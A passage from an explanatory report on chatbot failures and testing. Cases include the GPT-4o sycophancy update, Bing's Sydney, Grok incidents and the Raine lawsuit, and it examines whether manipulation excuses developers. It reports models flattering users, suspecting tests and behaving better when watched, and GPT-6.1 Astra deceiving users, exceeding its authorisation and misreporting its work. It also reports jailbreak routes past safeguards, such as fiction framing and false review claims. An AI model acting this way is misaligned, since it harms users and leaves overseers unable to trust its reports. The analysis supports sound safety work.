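Material from the outside world is harder to test for. A tester who asked Grok 4 for its surname a month before launch couldn't have found the MechaHitler meme, because the meme didn't exist yet. But the tester could have put an invented insult into the search results and checked whether Grok adopted it. Even without knowing the exact posts, a company can predict that strangers will post offensive things and that a chatbot connected to a search engine will read them.

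Some newer tests include more of the finished product. In May 2026, Anthropic announced an addition to Petri called Dish, which runs a model with its real system prompt and surrounding software. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* recommends Dish for realistic tests of coding agents. A comparable test of a social-media chatbot would need realistic threads, search results, user profiles and filters.

### Models that suspect a test

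A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a real user. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts of its own behaviour came from tests or ordinary use. It classified 98.9 to 100% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, but only about 5% of transcripts from real use or deployment simulation. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions.

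A model that can identify a test when asked was not necessarily thinking about being tested at the time. Researchers found explicit suspicion of an alignment test in GPT-5.2's written reasoning in 1.2 to 26.8% of samples from two groups of such tests, compared with 0.018% in real use. The Institute for Security and Technology reports that Claude Mythos Preview privately considered the possibility of a test in about 29% of transcripts.

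These rates come from different tests of different models, so they aren't directly comparable. A model can also suspect it is being tested without behaving differently. But the more often it suspects a test, the less unsuspecting behaviour testers have for comparison, and the less reassuring a good result is.

Anthropic tried to make Petri's scenarios more believable by rewriting the instructions and adding a model that rejected implausible messages from the auditor. Together, the changes reduced openly expressed suspicion by a median of 47.3% for Claude models. But they also made opportunities to misbehave less conspicuous, and some models didn't notice them. A lower rate of misbehaviour in a more realistic test can therefore mean that the model missed the opportunities.

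The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes other forms of oversight, including monitoring systems in use and investigating incidents afterwards. These become more important if models can reliably recognise tests. However, the possibility that a model recognised a test is a much weaker excuse for missing a failure on a plain prompt. A tester who asks whether Musk or a baseball player should bat sends the same words as a curious user, so the wording doesn't distinguish the test from ordinary use.

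## What companies tested before release and what they missed

OpenAI ran several kinds of test on its April 2025 update to GPT-4o and still released a model so flattering that the company withdrew it within days. Users didn't have to manipulate the chatbot to get the bad answers. OpenAI later published what most of the tests had shown, so we can see how testing failed to stop a problem that appeared in ordinary use.

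### The GPT-4o update

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes some of the replies that users reported. ChatGPT praised a plan to sell literal "shit on a stick". When a user claimed they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, it said it was proud of them for speaking their truth. Another user said that, after an hour of conversation, ChatGPT insisted they were a divine messenger.

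Some of these people were probably testing how far the flattery would go, and people share the worst replies. But asking for an opinion of a bad business idea isn't a trick, and OpenAI didn't say it was. OpenAI admitted that the update had made the model "noticeably more sycophantic" and that it also encouraged users' anger and impulsive decisions.

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began the rollout |
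| Friday 25 April | Completed it |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the model was misbehaving and edited the system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | Began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours |
| Friday 2 May | Published its detailed account |

About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement that came before the detailed one.

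The update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Here is an invented example of how that can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.3 points higher than a flattering one. The new ratings signal scores the flattering answer 0.2 higher, and another change adds a further 0.2 to its score. The candid answer still scores 0.1 higher overall with either change alone, but with both, the flattering answer scores 0.1 higher and training makes answers like it more common.

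Training may not have been the only cause. Georgetown Law quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who said the update "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects". OpenAI's account doesn't mention testing the new model with the old system message, so outsiders can't tell how much the training and the new message each contributed.

### Why the tests missed it

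| Test | What it looked for | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Skill at maths, coding and chat, plus personality and usefulness | Results "generally looked good" |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | OpenAI reports no warning |
| Expert hands-on testing | Whether the model felt helpful, respectful and true to OpenAI's stated values | Some testers thought it "felt" slightly off |
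| A/B test | Ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI says the safety evaluations that could block a launch were "mostly focused on direct harms performed by a malicious user." It measured some kinds of misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deception, but mainly to track progress. It reserved red-teaming for the most advanced models and risky new features, and it doesn't say whether this update qualified. Tests focused on malicious users were poorly suited to catching a chatbot that gives harmful advice to a well-meaning person.

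The A/B test was misleading because people often like flattery. A larger test would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. The company had also trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings, so high ratings in the test may have shown only that the training had worked.

OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so catching it was left to the expert testers. None of them explicitly flagged it, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI launched the model despite these concerns because users in the A/B test had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Willison thought the company's biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the testers.

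In OpenAI's defense, testers' unease can be a weak sign that an update is faulty. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, estimated that the company had hundreds of signals to check, and noted that models often seem odd in ways that are hard to identify. Suppose 5 of every 100 updates have a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about 4 of those 5 and 19 of the 95 good ones. Only 4 of the 23 updates that worry them, or 17%, are bad. A company that cancelled all 23 would lose almost five good updates for every bad one it stopped.

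But the company could also have spent another day testing. If engineers had given the old and new versions 100 bad business ideas and risky personal decisions to respond to, they would probably have noticed the difference, since it was obvious to users within two days.

OpenAI could have thought of that test before release. Its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, already prohibited sycophancy. Staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o "for a while", and researchers had published sets of questions for measuring sycophancy. The effect of memory would have been harder to test because, as Lambert notes, OpenAI would have had to invent users with realistic histories.

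OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let problems with personality, reliability or deception block a release, even when the evidence was a tester's judgment and the A/B results looked good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It hadn't announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be slight.

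Georgetown Law pointed out in July 2025 that OpenAI had published only general summaries of its fixes and hadn't arranged for outsiders to verify them. It also asked who had approved the update and what score would have stopped it. OpenAI explains neither in its account.

### Bing and long conversations

Two years earlier, Microsoft had run into trouble with long conversations. It released a chatbot in its Bing search engine to a limited group of users on 7 February 2023. During a two-hour conversation with Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, the chatbot called itself Sydney, told him it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Roose had asked about its hidden desires and admitted pushing it out of its comfort zone, so Microsoft could reasonably have called that conversation adversarial.

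"Adversarial prompting" doesn't describe another widely shared exchange, in which a user asked where the new Avatar film was showing. The chatbot insisted that the year was still 2022 and, when the user disagreed, told them they had not been a good user.

In a blog post on 15 February, Microsoft said that sessions of 15 or more questions could make the chatbot repeat itself or reply in a tone Microsoft hadn't intended. It said long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering. The model also sometimes mirrored the user's tone, but Microsoft said that this took a lot of prompting and that most people wouldn't encounter it. The same post reported that 71% of ratings for the AI's answers were positive, so, as with GPT-4o, the ratings didn't warn of the problem.

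On 17 February, Microsoft limited each session to five questions. It said only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages, which supports its claim that most users were unaffected. But a tester could have reached the fifteenth question in less than an hour.

Microsoft could have found the chatbot's general weakness in the lab, though perhaps not the declaration of love. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things would be impossible to discover there. But in November 2022 somebody had complained on Microsoft's support forum that a Bing chatbot called "Sidney" was rude and insulting. Microsoft later told The Verge that Sydney was the code name of a chat feature, based on earlier models, that it had begun testing in India in late 2020. The complaint may therefore concern a different model, and one complaint is easy to overlook. Still, the complaint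 was a good reason to have testers argue with the new chatbot for an hour before launch.

### OpenAI holds back a model

OpenAI has since stopped a release because of how a model behaved. On 28 September 2026, it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). The model was due in October and, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (CNA, 2026), people expected it to appear in ChatGPT and Codex.

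According to the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy than before but fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it told users about its work. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and didn't always accurately disclose what it had done.

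These are failures of everyday behaviour. Someone who asks an assistant to tidy a folder could lose files if the assistant goes beyond the request, and if it misreports what it did, they may not find out. But OpenAI's statements don't show whether it also tested for flattery, hate speech or bad advice to people in distress.

It was also an easier decision than the one over GPT-4o, because the model did poorly on the tests. We still don't know whether OpenAI would hold back a model that scored excellently but made its testers uneasy.

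Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, praised the decision to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra but argued that a private company shouldn't make it alone, because delays cost money and rivals may be less careful. The same day, the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI plans to build future versions on the base model it used for GPT-6.1 Astra.

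OpenAI's board has a safety committee that can also intervene. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that scrutinises OpenAI's restructuring, quotes testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". This is evidence that the committee uses its power, but it isn't clear from the quotation what was wrong with the models.

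### The new review rules

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, describes the reviews in detail.

Before staff can use a model outside its isolated research environment, OpenAI checks whether the model tries to get around restrictions. It also replays records of past coding work to see how the new model behaves. Before public release, it runs more alignment and safety tests, attacks the model with automated tools and reviews the alarms set off during staff use. Outside testers examine the most capable models. After release, AI agents and human reviewers look for misbehaviour by the model, attempts to copy it, and people using it for cyberattacks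 or biological weapons.

Having staff use the model first is a kind of staged rollout, and it should expose faults like those in GPT-6.1 Astra. It is less likely to expose faults like GPT-4o's, because programmers at an AI company rarely ask their work assistant whether to stop taking their medication. Replaying their coding sessions won't test how the model answers that question either. The further tests before public release may cover such conversations, but the dangers listed in the article are mostly about security.

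Two related OpenAI measures also concentrate on severe risks. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* sets out guidelines for the evidence a developer should have before continuing a major training run, which is a separate decision from releasing a chatbot to the public. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announces that four outside organisations will examine OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. One of them, Transluce, has previously found harmful answers to innocent questions, so this programme has a better chance of catching everyday failures if its assessors are free to look for them.

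OpenAI's rules don't bind other companies. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to three companies, including xAI.

### Government testing before release

The US government tests some unreleased models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. OpenAI and Anthropic were already taking part voluntarily when the government added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in 2026. Rozen and Godoy report in *Factbox-What we know about US stress tests of Google, xAI and Microsoft* that the scientists running the tests focus on threats such as cyberattacks on American infrastructure, chemical and biological weapons, and the corruption of training data.

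Anthropic and OpenAI tested for what a skilled attacker could do, and the testing has been useful for that. Anthropic said the testing had shown that a user could get past its safeguards by falsely claiming that a human had reviewed a request or by swapping characters in the text. OpenAI learned of a flaw that could have let an attacker take control of the computer its ChatGPT agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

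An examiner testing whether a chatbot will help with nerve agents has no reason to ask it whether Musk is fitter than LeBron James. Grok could pass every test of this kind and still praise Hitler on X. The government's scientists have also published voluntary guidelines on incorrect answers and leaks of private health information, but the guidelines leave the testing to the companies.

Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #79*, reported that in August the White House had announced a framework for evaluating the capabilities of frontier AI but wasn't making it public. Outsiders therefore can't check whether it covers everyday behaviour. Jackson proposes that governments should assess models before release, but a government that tested only for threats to national security could still miss another model like GPT-4o.

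### What existing checklists require

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a generative AI profile, AI 600-1, in July 2024. It lists 12 risks, including hateful content, confidently stated falsehoods and emotional dependence on a chatbot, so it covers everyday behaviour fairly well. NIST suggests that developers set minimum standards for "go/no-go" decisions, test in conditions that resemble real use, collect feedback from the public and keep a way to switch the system off. But the profile is voluntary and lets developers choose the test questions and the pass mark, so a company could follow much of it without testing whether its chatbot flatters people.

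The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, is stricter about a smaller set of dangers. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models. Signatories must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks of comparable size and report serious incidents. A model that encourages delusions in many of its 500 million users might count as one of these other risks, but a chatbot that insults people or overpraises its owner probably wouldn't.

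In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it complies with the EU code and a Californian law. The framework is also limited to catastrophic and systemic risks.

OpenAI's 2025 reforms are best suited to the failures in this dispute because they allow the company to block a release over a problem with a chatbot's personality. But OpenAI didn't publish a pass mark or say who could overrule a worried tester.

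### A checklist for everyday failures

These documents and the incidents suggest seven steps to take alongside red-teaming before any update that could change the chatbot's answers, even a one-line edit to the system prompt.

1. Ask plain questions about sensitive subjects, such as race, suicide and diet, and about the company's owner and rivals. Swap the names to check for favouritism. If the product makes images, include plain requests for those too.
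2. Put the same questions to the version already in use, and investigate anything that has become worse.
3. Hold long conversations, including some with simulated users who are distressed, deluded or argumentative.
4. Test the finished product, with its real system prompt, filters and search tools. Use accounts for different kinds of users and feed in live posts, some of them hostile.
5. Let experienced testers delay the release until someone has investigated their concerns.
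6. Release the update to a small share of users first, with a written rule for stopping that doesn't rely on their ratings.
7. Keep the old version ready and practise switching back to it.

The question set needn't be expensive. Asking 500 questions 20 times on each of two versions produces 20,000 answers. If an automated grader wrongly flagged 1% of them, it would raise about 200 false alarms, which one person could read in an afternoon. Companies already do something similar for attacks. OpenAI says it reran jailbreaks from earlier testing on GPT-6 Astra to make sure they no longer worked. It could also keep ordinary questions that had once produced bad answers and rerun them the same way.

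The table applies the first six steps to the main incidents. "Yes" means that the step would probably have exposed the failure.

| Failure | Plain questions | Old version | Long chats | Finished product | Testers' veto | Staged release | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Perhaps | No | No | Yes | Perhaps | No | It repeated slurs on request |
| Bing, 2023 | Perhaps | No | Yes | Perhaps | Perhaps | Yes | The limited release exposed it |
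| Tessa, 2023 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Perhaps | Perhaps | Two people got the same weight-loss target |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Yes | Yes | Perhaps | Yes | Yes | Perhaps | Testers felt uneasy, and users soon noticed |
| Meta's chatbots, 2025 | Perhaps | Perhaps | Yes | Yes | Yes | Perhaps | Staff had warned about sexual role-play with minors |
| ChatGPT in long crises, 2025 | No | Perhaps | Yes | Perhaps | Perhaps | No | OpenAI said its safeguards could weaken |
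| Grok on "white genocide", May 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | It appeared in replies on unrelated subjects |
| Grok on Hitler, July 2025 | Perhaps | Perhaps | No | Yes | Perhaps | Perhaps | xAI traced it to instructions in the X bot |
| Grok on Musk, November 2025 | Yes | Perhaps | No | Yes | Perhaps | Perhaps | Changing the name changed the answer |
| Grok's edited photos, from December 2025 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Perhaps | Yes | Plain requests worked in most of Reuters' tests |

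Testing the finished product does best, with eight "yes" entries out of ten. The flaw was often in something that a test of the model alone would have left out, such as Grok's instructions on X or the age on a teenager's account. Comparing a product with its old version does worse, partly because Tay and Grok's photo editing were new, so there was little to compare them with.

The "perhaps" entries for staged release mostly reflect doubt about what the company would have monitored. OpenAI's A/B test, for example, relied on users' approval. xAI's early trials of Grok 4.1 on real requests didn't prevent the flattery of Musk, either because the flattery hadn't appeared yet or because nobody at xAI acted on it.

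### Where hindsight enters

The table makes the checklist look better than it is, because a list drawn up from past failures is bound to catch most of them. The table also leaves out failures that never became public and good updates that the checklist would have delayed, and nobody has counts of either.

The entries are fairest where the company had a warning before the failure. Cass knew that Tessa's new feature had already given an answer outside the charity's guidelines. Campaigners had warned xAI that its image generator would be used to undress people. An instruction to protect Musk from criticism had embarrassed xAI in February 2025, so questions about him were an obvious thing to test by November. Judging Tay relies more on hindsight because few companies in 2016 had seen a crowd organise against a chatbot, though testing whether it would repeat a slur required no foresight.

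We can partly avoid the problem by asking whether the reforms OpenAI announced in May 2025 would have prevented later failures at xAI. One of those reforms was a sycophancy test, and xAI ran one on Grok 4.1. But xAI released the model even though it scored much worse than Grok 4, and the test didn't measure favouritism towards Musk. So the reform would have helped only if a bad score could stop the launch and xAI had also tested for that favouritism.

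Nearly any test would have caught Grok's repeated references to South Africa in May 2025, but xAI says that whoever edited the system prompt bypassed its review. To prevent that, the company needs software that blocks a new system prompt until the tests have run and a second person has approved it.

Some failures will still get through testing, so the last step is a rollback plan. OpenAI spent a weekend deciding to restore the old GPT-4o, then took about a day to do it. xAI's faulty instructions were live for 16 hours, and Tay ran for about as long. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but that system covers its research work, not the public ChatGPT. Even for a public chatbot, the slow part is usually noticing the problem and deciding to act, so the plan should name someone with the authority to switch off the update, including at night and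 on weekends.

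## Whether foreseeable manipulation is an excuse

A company can be right that users manipulated its chatbot and still be at fault, because it should have expected them to. Chair makers know that people stand on chairs to change light bulbs. If a chair collapses under someone standing on it, the maker can't escape blame by saying it was meant only for sitting. Anyone who releases a chatbot to millions of people likewise knows that some of them will lie to it, goad it or paste in a trick they found online.

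### Where the idea comes from

Safety engineers call this reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the EU AI Act defines as use outside a system's intended purpose that "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". "Interaction with other systems" might cover Grok 4's search for its own surname, which turned up the MechaHitler meme. The Act requires makers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to assess the risks of foreseeable misuse as well as those of intended use. A general chatbot usually isn't high-risk, so that duty wouldn't apply to most of the incidents in this dispute.

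American product liability law, which varies by state, has used a similar idea for decades. In a design-defect claim, the plaintiff argues that the product's design made it too dangerous. Under Barker v. Lull Engineering, a 1978 California decision, a plaintiff can win by showing that the product was less safe than ordinary consumers would expect when they used it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. A plaintiff can also win if the design's risks outweighed its benefits. In a failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiff argues that the maker didn't tell users about a danger it knew of or should have known of.

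In California, misuse defeats a product liability claim completely only if it was the sole cause of the harm and was so extraordinary that the maker couldn't reasonably have foreseen it. Lesser misuse can still reduce the damages. If a jury put the loss at $1 million and the user's share of the blame at 40%, the company would pay $600,000.

Plaintiffs can also sue for negligence, which depends on whether the company took reasonable care. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula. Failing to take a precaution is careless if

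B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a set of tests costs $50,000 and would cut the chance of a $1 million harm by 10 percentage points. The tests are worth $100,000, so skipping them is careless, even if the harm would begin with a troll. But if only a bizarre 300-word prompt could trigger the fault, the tests might cut the chance by a hundredth of a percentage point, which is worth $100. Manipulation therefore matters in the formula mainly through how likely it is.

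### How much a company has to foresee

Whether an attack was foreseeable depends on how specifically it is described. Developers can foresee every attack if they only have to predict that some people will try to jailbreak the chatbot, but none if they have to predict the exact 300 words someone will type. Much of the disagreement comes from people choosing whichever description suits them.

American courts faced this problem long before chatbots. In Moran v. Fabergé (1975), a teenager poured cologne on a lit candle to scent it, and the flames burned her friend. Maryland's highest court sided with the friend. It held that Fabergé could be liable if it could foresee that its flammable cologne would eventually end up near a flame, even if it couldn't foresee anyone using it to scent a candle.

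Predictable misuse doesn't always make the manufacturer liable. In Venezia v. Miller Brewing (1980), an eight-year-old threw a glass beer bottle at a telephone pole and was hurt when it shattered. A federal appeals court ruled for the brewer, even though it was predictable that children would smash bottles.

A sensible standard for chatbots is to describe the misuse in just enough detail that a tester could have tried it. "Someone will say that a question about suicide is for a story" is specific enough to test, and so is "someone will ask Grok to undress a stranger". The common techniques in GAO's covert investigation would also count as foreseeable, but a new kind of attack that nobody had described before release would not.

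### The EU's new liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers software, including AI systems, whether installed or used online. In the United States, it is still disputed whether a chatbot's output can make it a defective product.

Courts applying the directive must consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use when deciding whether it is defective. According to the preamble, this includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as the predictable behaviour of children. A company also remains liable for a defect that its software update introduces, and such an update could include an overnight edit to a system prompt.

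Whether a user's own conduct affects compensation depends on who was hurt. A court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was partly at fault, but the company still owes the victim the full amount if somebody else was. Under this rule, the malice of the people who asked Grok to undress Julie Yukari wouldn't reduce what xAI owed someone in her position.

She would still have to prove a defect and damage of a kind covered by the directive. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, but not humiliation or a ruined reputation on its own.

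It is harder to say whether the new directive covers a chatbot's bad advice, because its preamble excludes information from the definition of a product. In 2021, under the old directive, the EU's top court held that a newspaper wasn't a defective product even though its health column had given a reader harmful advice about putting grated horseradish on the skin. Courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's diet tips are information too, as an AI company could argue, or whether the defective product is the software that composed them, as the injured user could reply.

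### The case for blaming the user

A user who deliberately breaks the rules, like the one who asked Grok how to break into Will Stancil's house, has made a choice, and it seems unfair to treat the company as though it had made that choice. A person who spends hours getting round refusals has also had plenty of warning that the company doesn't allow what they want. If companies always paid for the harm, honest customers would bear some of the cost through higher prices.

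Safeguards also block some harmless requests from other users. Suppose a chatbot gets 100 million requests a day, and 10,000 of them are attempts at manipulation. A filter that stops 90% of those attempts but wrongly refuses 0.5% of everything else would stop 9,000 attempts and refuse about 500,000 harmless requests, or roughly 55 for each attempt it stops. Those might include a nurse's question about overdoses. That many wrong refusals would be justified if the attackers wanted help making nerve agents, but not if they wanted rude poems.

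Holding companies responsible for every possible input would be worse still. Franco's attacks succeeded at least sometimes against every Claude model tested, so no developer could meet that standard, and small companies might give up on chatbots. Juries also judge after the fact, when a trick nobody had thought of has become well known and looks obvious.

These are good reasons to limit liability, and the law already takes most of them into account. Hand's burden B can include the harm to people who get needless refusals, and comparative fault lets a jury blame both sides. The arguments are strongest against an adult who sought a harmful answer and then complains about it. They are much weaker when the victim is a stranger who never used the chatbot, or when the user is a child or someone in a crisis.

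A company's terms of use don't help it much either. By banning a particular use, it usually shows that it saw the use coming.

### OpenAI's defence in Raine v. OpenAI

Courts have decided very little about manipulation so far. It matters most in the case about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT.

His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI*, includes claims of defective design and failure to warn. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces wrongful death suit over teen's suicide after ChatGPT conversations* (2025) quotes the complaint's allegation that the death was "not a glitch or unforeseen edge case" but the predictable result of design choices. The law firm Tyson & Mendes highlights an allegation that OpenAI had the technical ability to detect such a crisis and intervene, but didn't use it.

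OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025. It blamed the harm on Raine's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, according to IBTimes UK's *Adam Raine*. It cited its usage policies, which "prohibit the use of ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm", as quoted in PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's 'misuse' of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT directed Raine to support more than 100 times and that he repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the warnings.

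The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Raine for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act", as Gizmodo reported.

"Unforeseeable" is the hardest of OpenAI's words to defend. OpenAI had banned this use and trained ChatGPT to suggest crisis lines, and it had no reason to do either unless it expected suicidal people to use the product. The 100 referrals help both sides, because they suggest that a safeguard worked many times but also that the system repeatedly detected the danger and continued the conversation.

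Raine's pretence that his questions were for fiction would be OpenAI's best evidence of manipulation, since getting round a refusal is one of the usual tests of an adversarial prompt. But the New York Times reported in August 2025 that he got the idea from ChatGPT, which had told him it could discuss suicide for the purposes of fiction. If so, the product itself showed him how to get round its safeguard. Even if he had thought of the cover story himself, a tester could easily have tried it before release.

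OpenAI could win even if its misuse argument fails. Particle.news' *OpenAI Disputes Liability in Teen Suicide Case* reports that the company also pointed to risk factors in Raine's life that predated his use of ChatGPT. OpenAI also invoked Section 230, a US law that generally protects online services from liability for what other people post. Whether that law protects text written by a company's own chatbot is disputed.

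No court appears to have ruled on the misuse defence yet. In February 2026, a California court brought twelve cases against OpenAI together in San Francisco, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported that there were 33 by 1 December. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published the same day, describes families still waiting to learn whether the company can be held legally responsible.

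OpenAI makes a narrower argument in a federal case about the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The company says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This argument is more plausible than the claim that nobody could foresee violent people using ChatGPT, but its strength depends on what the gunman typed.

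### The states' lawsuits

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Florida had done so in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main accusation is that OpenAI deceived the public, and parents in particular, by saying its products were safe when they weren't. The states also allege that OpenAI tested too little before releasing new models and that some of its guardrails are easy to circumvent.

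Under this approach, if OpenAI promised parents a safe product, a guardrail that a teenager can talk their way past is evidence that the promise was false. The states also point to the 12+ and 13+ ratings OpenAI claimed for its app, which make it difficult to describe use by a 16-year-old as unexpected.

*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes OpenAI's response that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that "no system can be perfect". The second remark is true, but it is a better defence if OpenAI told parents the same thing.

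OpenAI could also argue that the states' examples come from people who worked hard to defeat the safeguards, so its safety claims were accurate for ordinary families. To show that, it would need figures for how often teenagers get harmful answers without trying to get around the safeguards. The states' claims are still only allegations, and nine state courts are considering similar ones, so the results may differ from state to state.

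### The Munich ruling on song lyrics

The clearest ruling on who is responsible for a chatbot's output comes from Germany. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine songs. OpenAI argued that users are responsible for the output because they produce it by typing the prompt.

On 11 November 2025, the Regional Court Munich I rejected that argument. The law firm Heuking (2025) explains that the court relied on the fact that simple prompts were enough to produce the lyrics. The judges held OpenAI responsible because it had chosen the training data, trained the models and designed their architecture, according to Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*.

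This ruling supports critics who say that a company can't blame the user for a harmful answer to a plain question. But it is a copyright ruling about nine songs, and under its reasoning the result might have been different if a user had needed a long or deceptive prompt. It also isn't final, because the case is pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich, according to the law-firm case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*.

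### Google's defence against Robby Starbuck

Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google for defamation in October 2025 over 22 statements by its AI tools, including false claims that he had committed sexual assault. Google asked the court to dismiss the case, saying he had deliberately misused the tools to make them "hallucinate". His lawyer called this "victim blaming" (Brittain, 2025, *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*).

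In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Meghan Adams (2026) refused to dismiss the case on 24 July. Starbuck had relied partly on "admissions" by the chatbot, which had supposedly told him that it gave false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and that Google had deliberately biased it against people like him. Google wanted the judge to infer that manipulative prompts had produced the admission of bias. Adams declined because, at this stage, Delaware judges must draw reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favour and ask only whether the claim is possible.

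So Google can make its argument about manipulation again once both sides have exchanged evidence. Its records may well show that the chatbot invented the figure of 2.8 million.

Starbuck's warnings could be more important than the admissions. He says he wrote to Google on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and the first of the 22 statements dates from 14 August. If those letters described the same falsehoods, Google already knew about the problem and didn't need to foresee it. Adams noted that the letters weren't in the record, so we can't yet tell what Google learned from them.

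A company can win such a case with good evidence. In Walters v. OpenAI, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 after seeing evidence of what warnings ChatGPT gave and how the reader came to see the false statement. Google cited that decision, but Adams pointed out that Google hadn't yet presented such evidence.

### What a company should disclose

Most of these disputes go on for so long because the company has the evidence and the public doesn't. A company that blames manipulation should be expected to publish five things within a few weeks:

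1. The full prompts, with the earlier conversation, any posts or pages the chatbot retrieved and the system prompt in force at the time. These would show whether someone tricked the chatbot or simply asked it a question.
2. The number of attempts and users. This should include how many people got the harmful output, how many tries each of them needed and how many people made similar requests without getting it.
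3. Results on the previous version. The company should run a replay test with the original prompt and a neutral rewording, and publish all four counts.
4. Recent changes to the model, system prompt, filters and search tools, with dates, including anything the company reversed after the incident.
5. The tests it ran before release, with the pass marks and results, and any warnings from testers. If nobody tried this kind of misuse, the company should say so.

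If one user made 400 attempts to get a harmful output and none of the 5,000 other people who asked something similar got it, publishing those numbers would help the company's reputation more than any statement about adversarial prompting. xAI's account of Grok's Hitler posts covers only part of this list, and xAI published no such account of Grok's flattery of Musk.

Privacy can justify withholding some of the prompts. Nobody should find their conversation about suicide on a company's blog because the company wants to defend itself. The company could ask for permission, remove identifying details or describe the conversation in general terms. But privacy is no reason to withhold the number of attempts or the dates of software changes, which reveal nothing private.

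Security is a good reason to withhold a working jailbreak, instructions for an attack or the exact rules of a filter. That reason weakens once the company has fixed the fault, though the same prompt may still work on a rival's chatbot. Companies could follow the practice in software security, where researchers often give a vendor about 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Test questions also need some protection because developers may train future models on published ones, which would make the scores unreliable. The company can publish the topics and a few examples instead.

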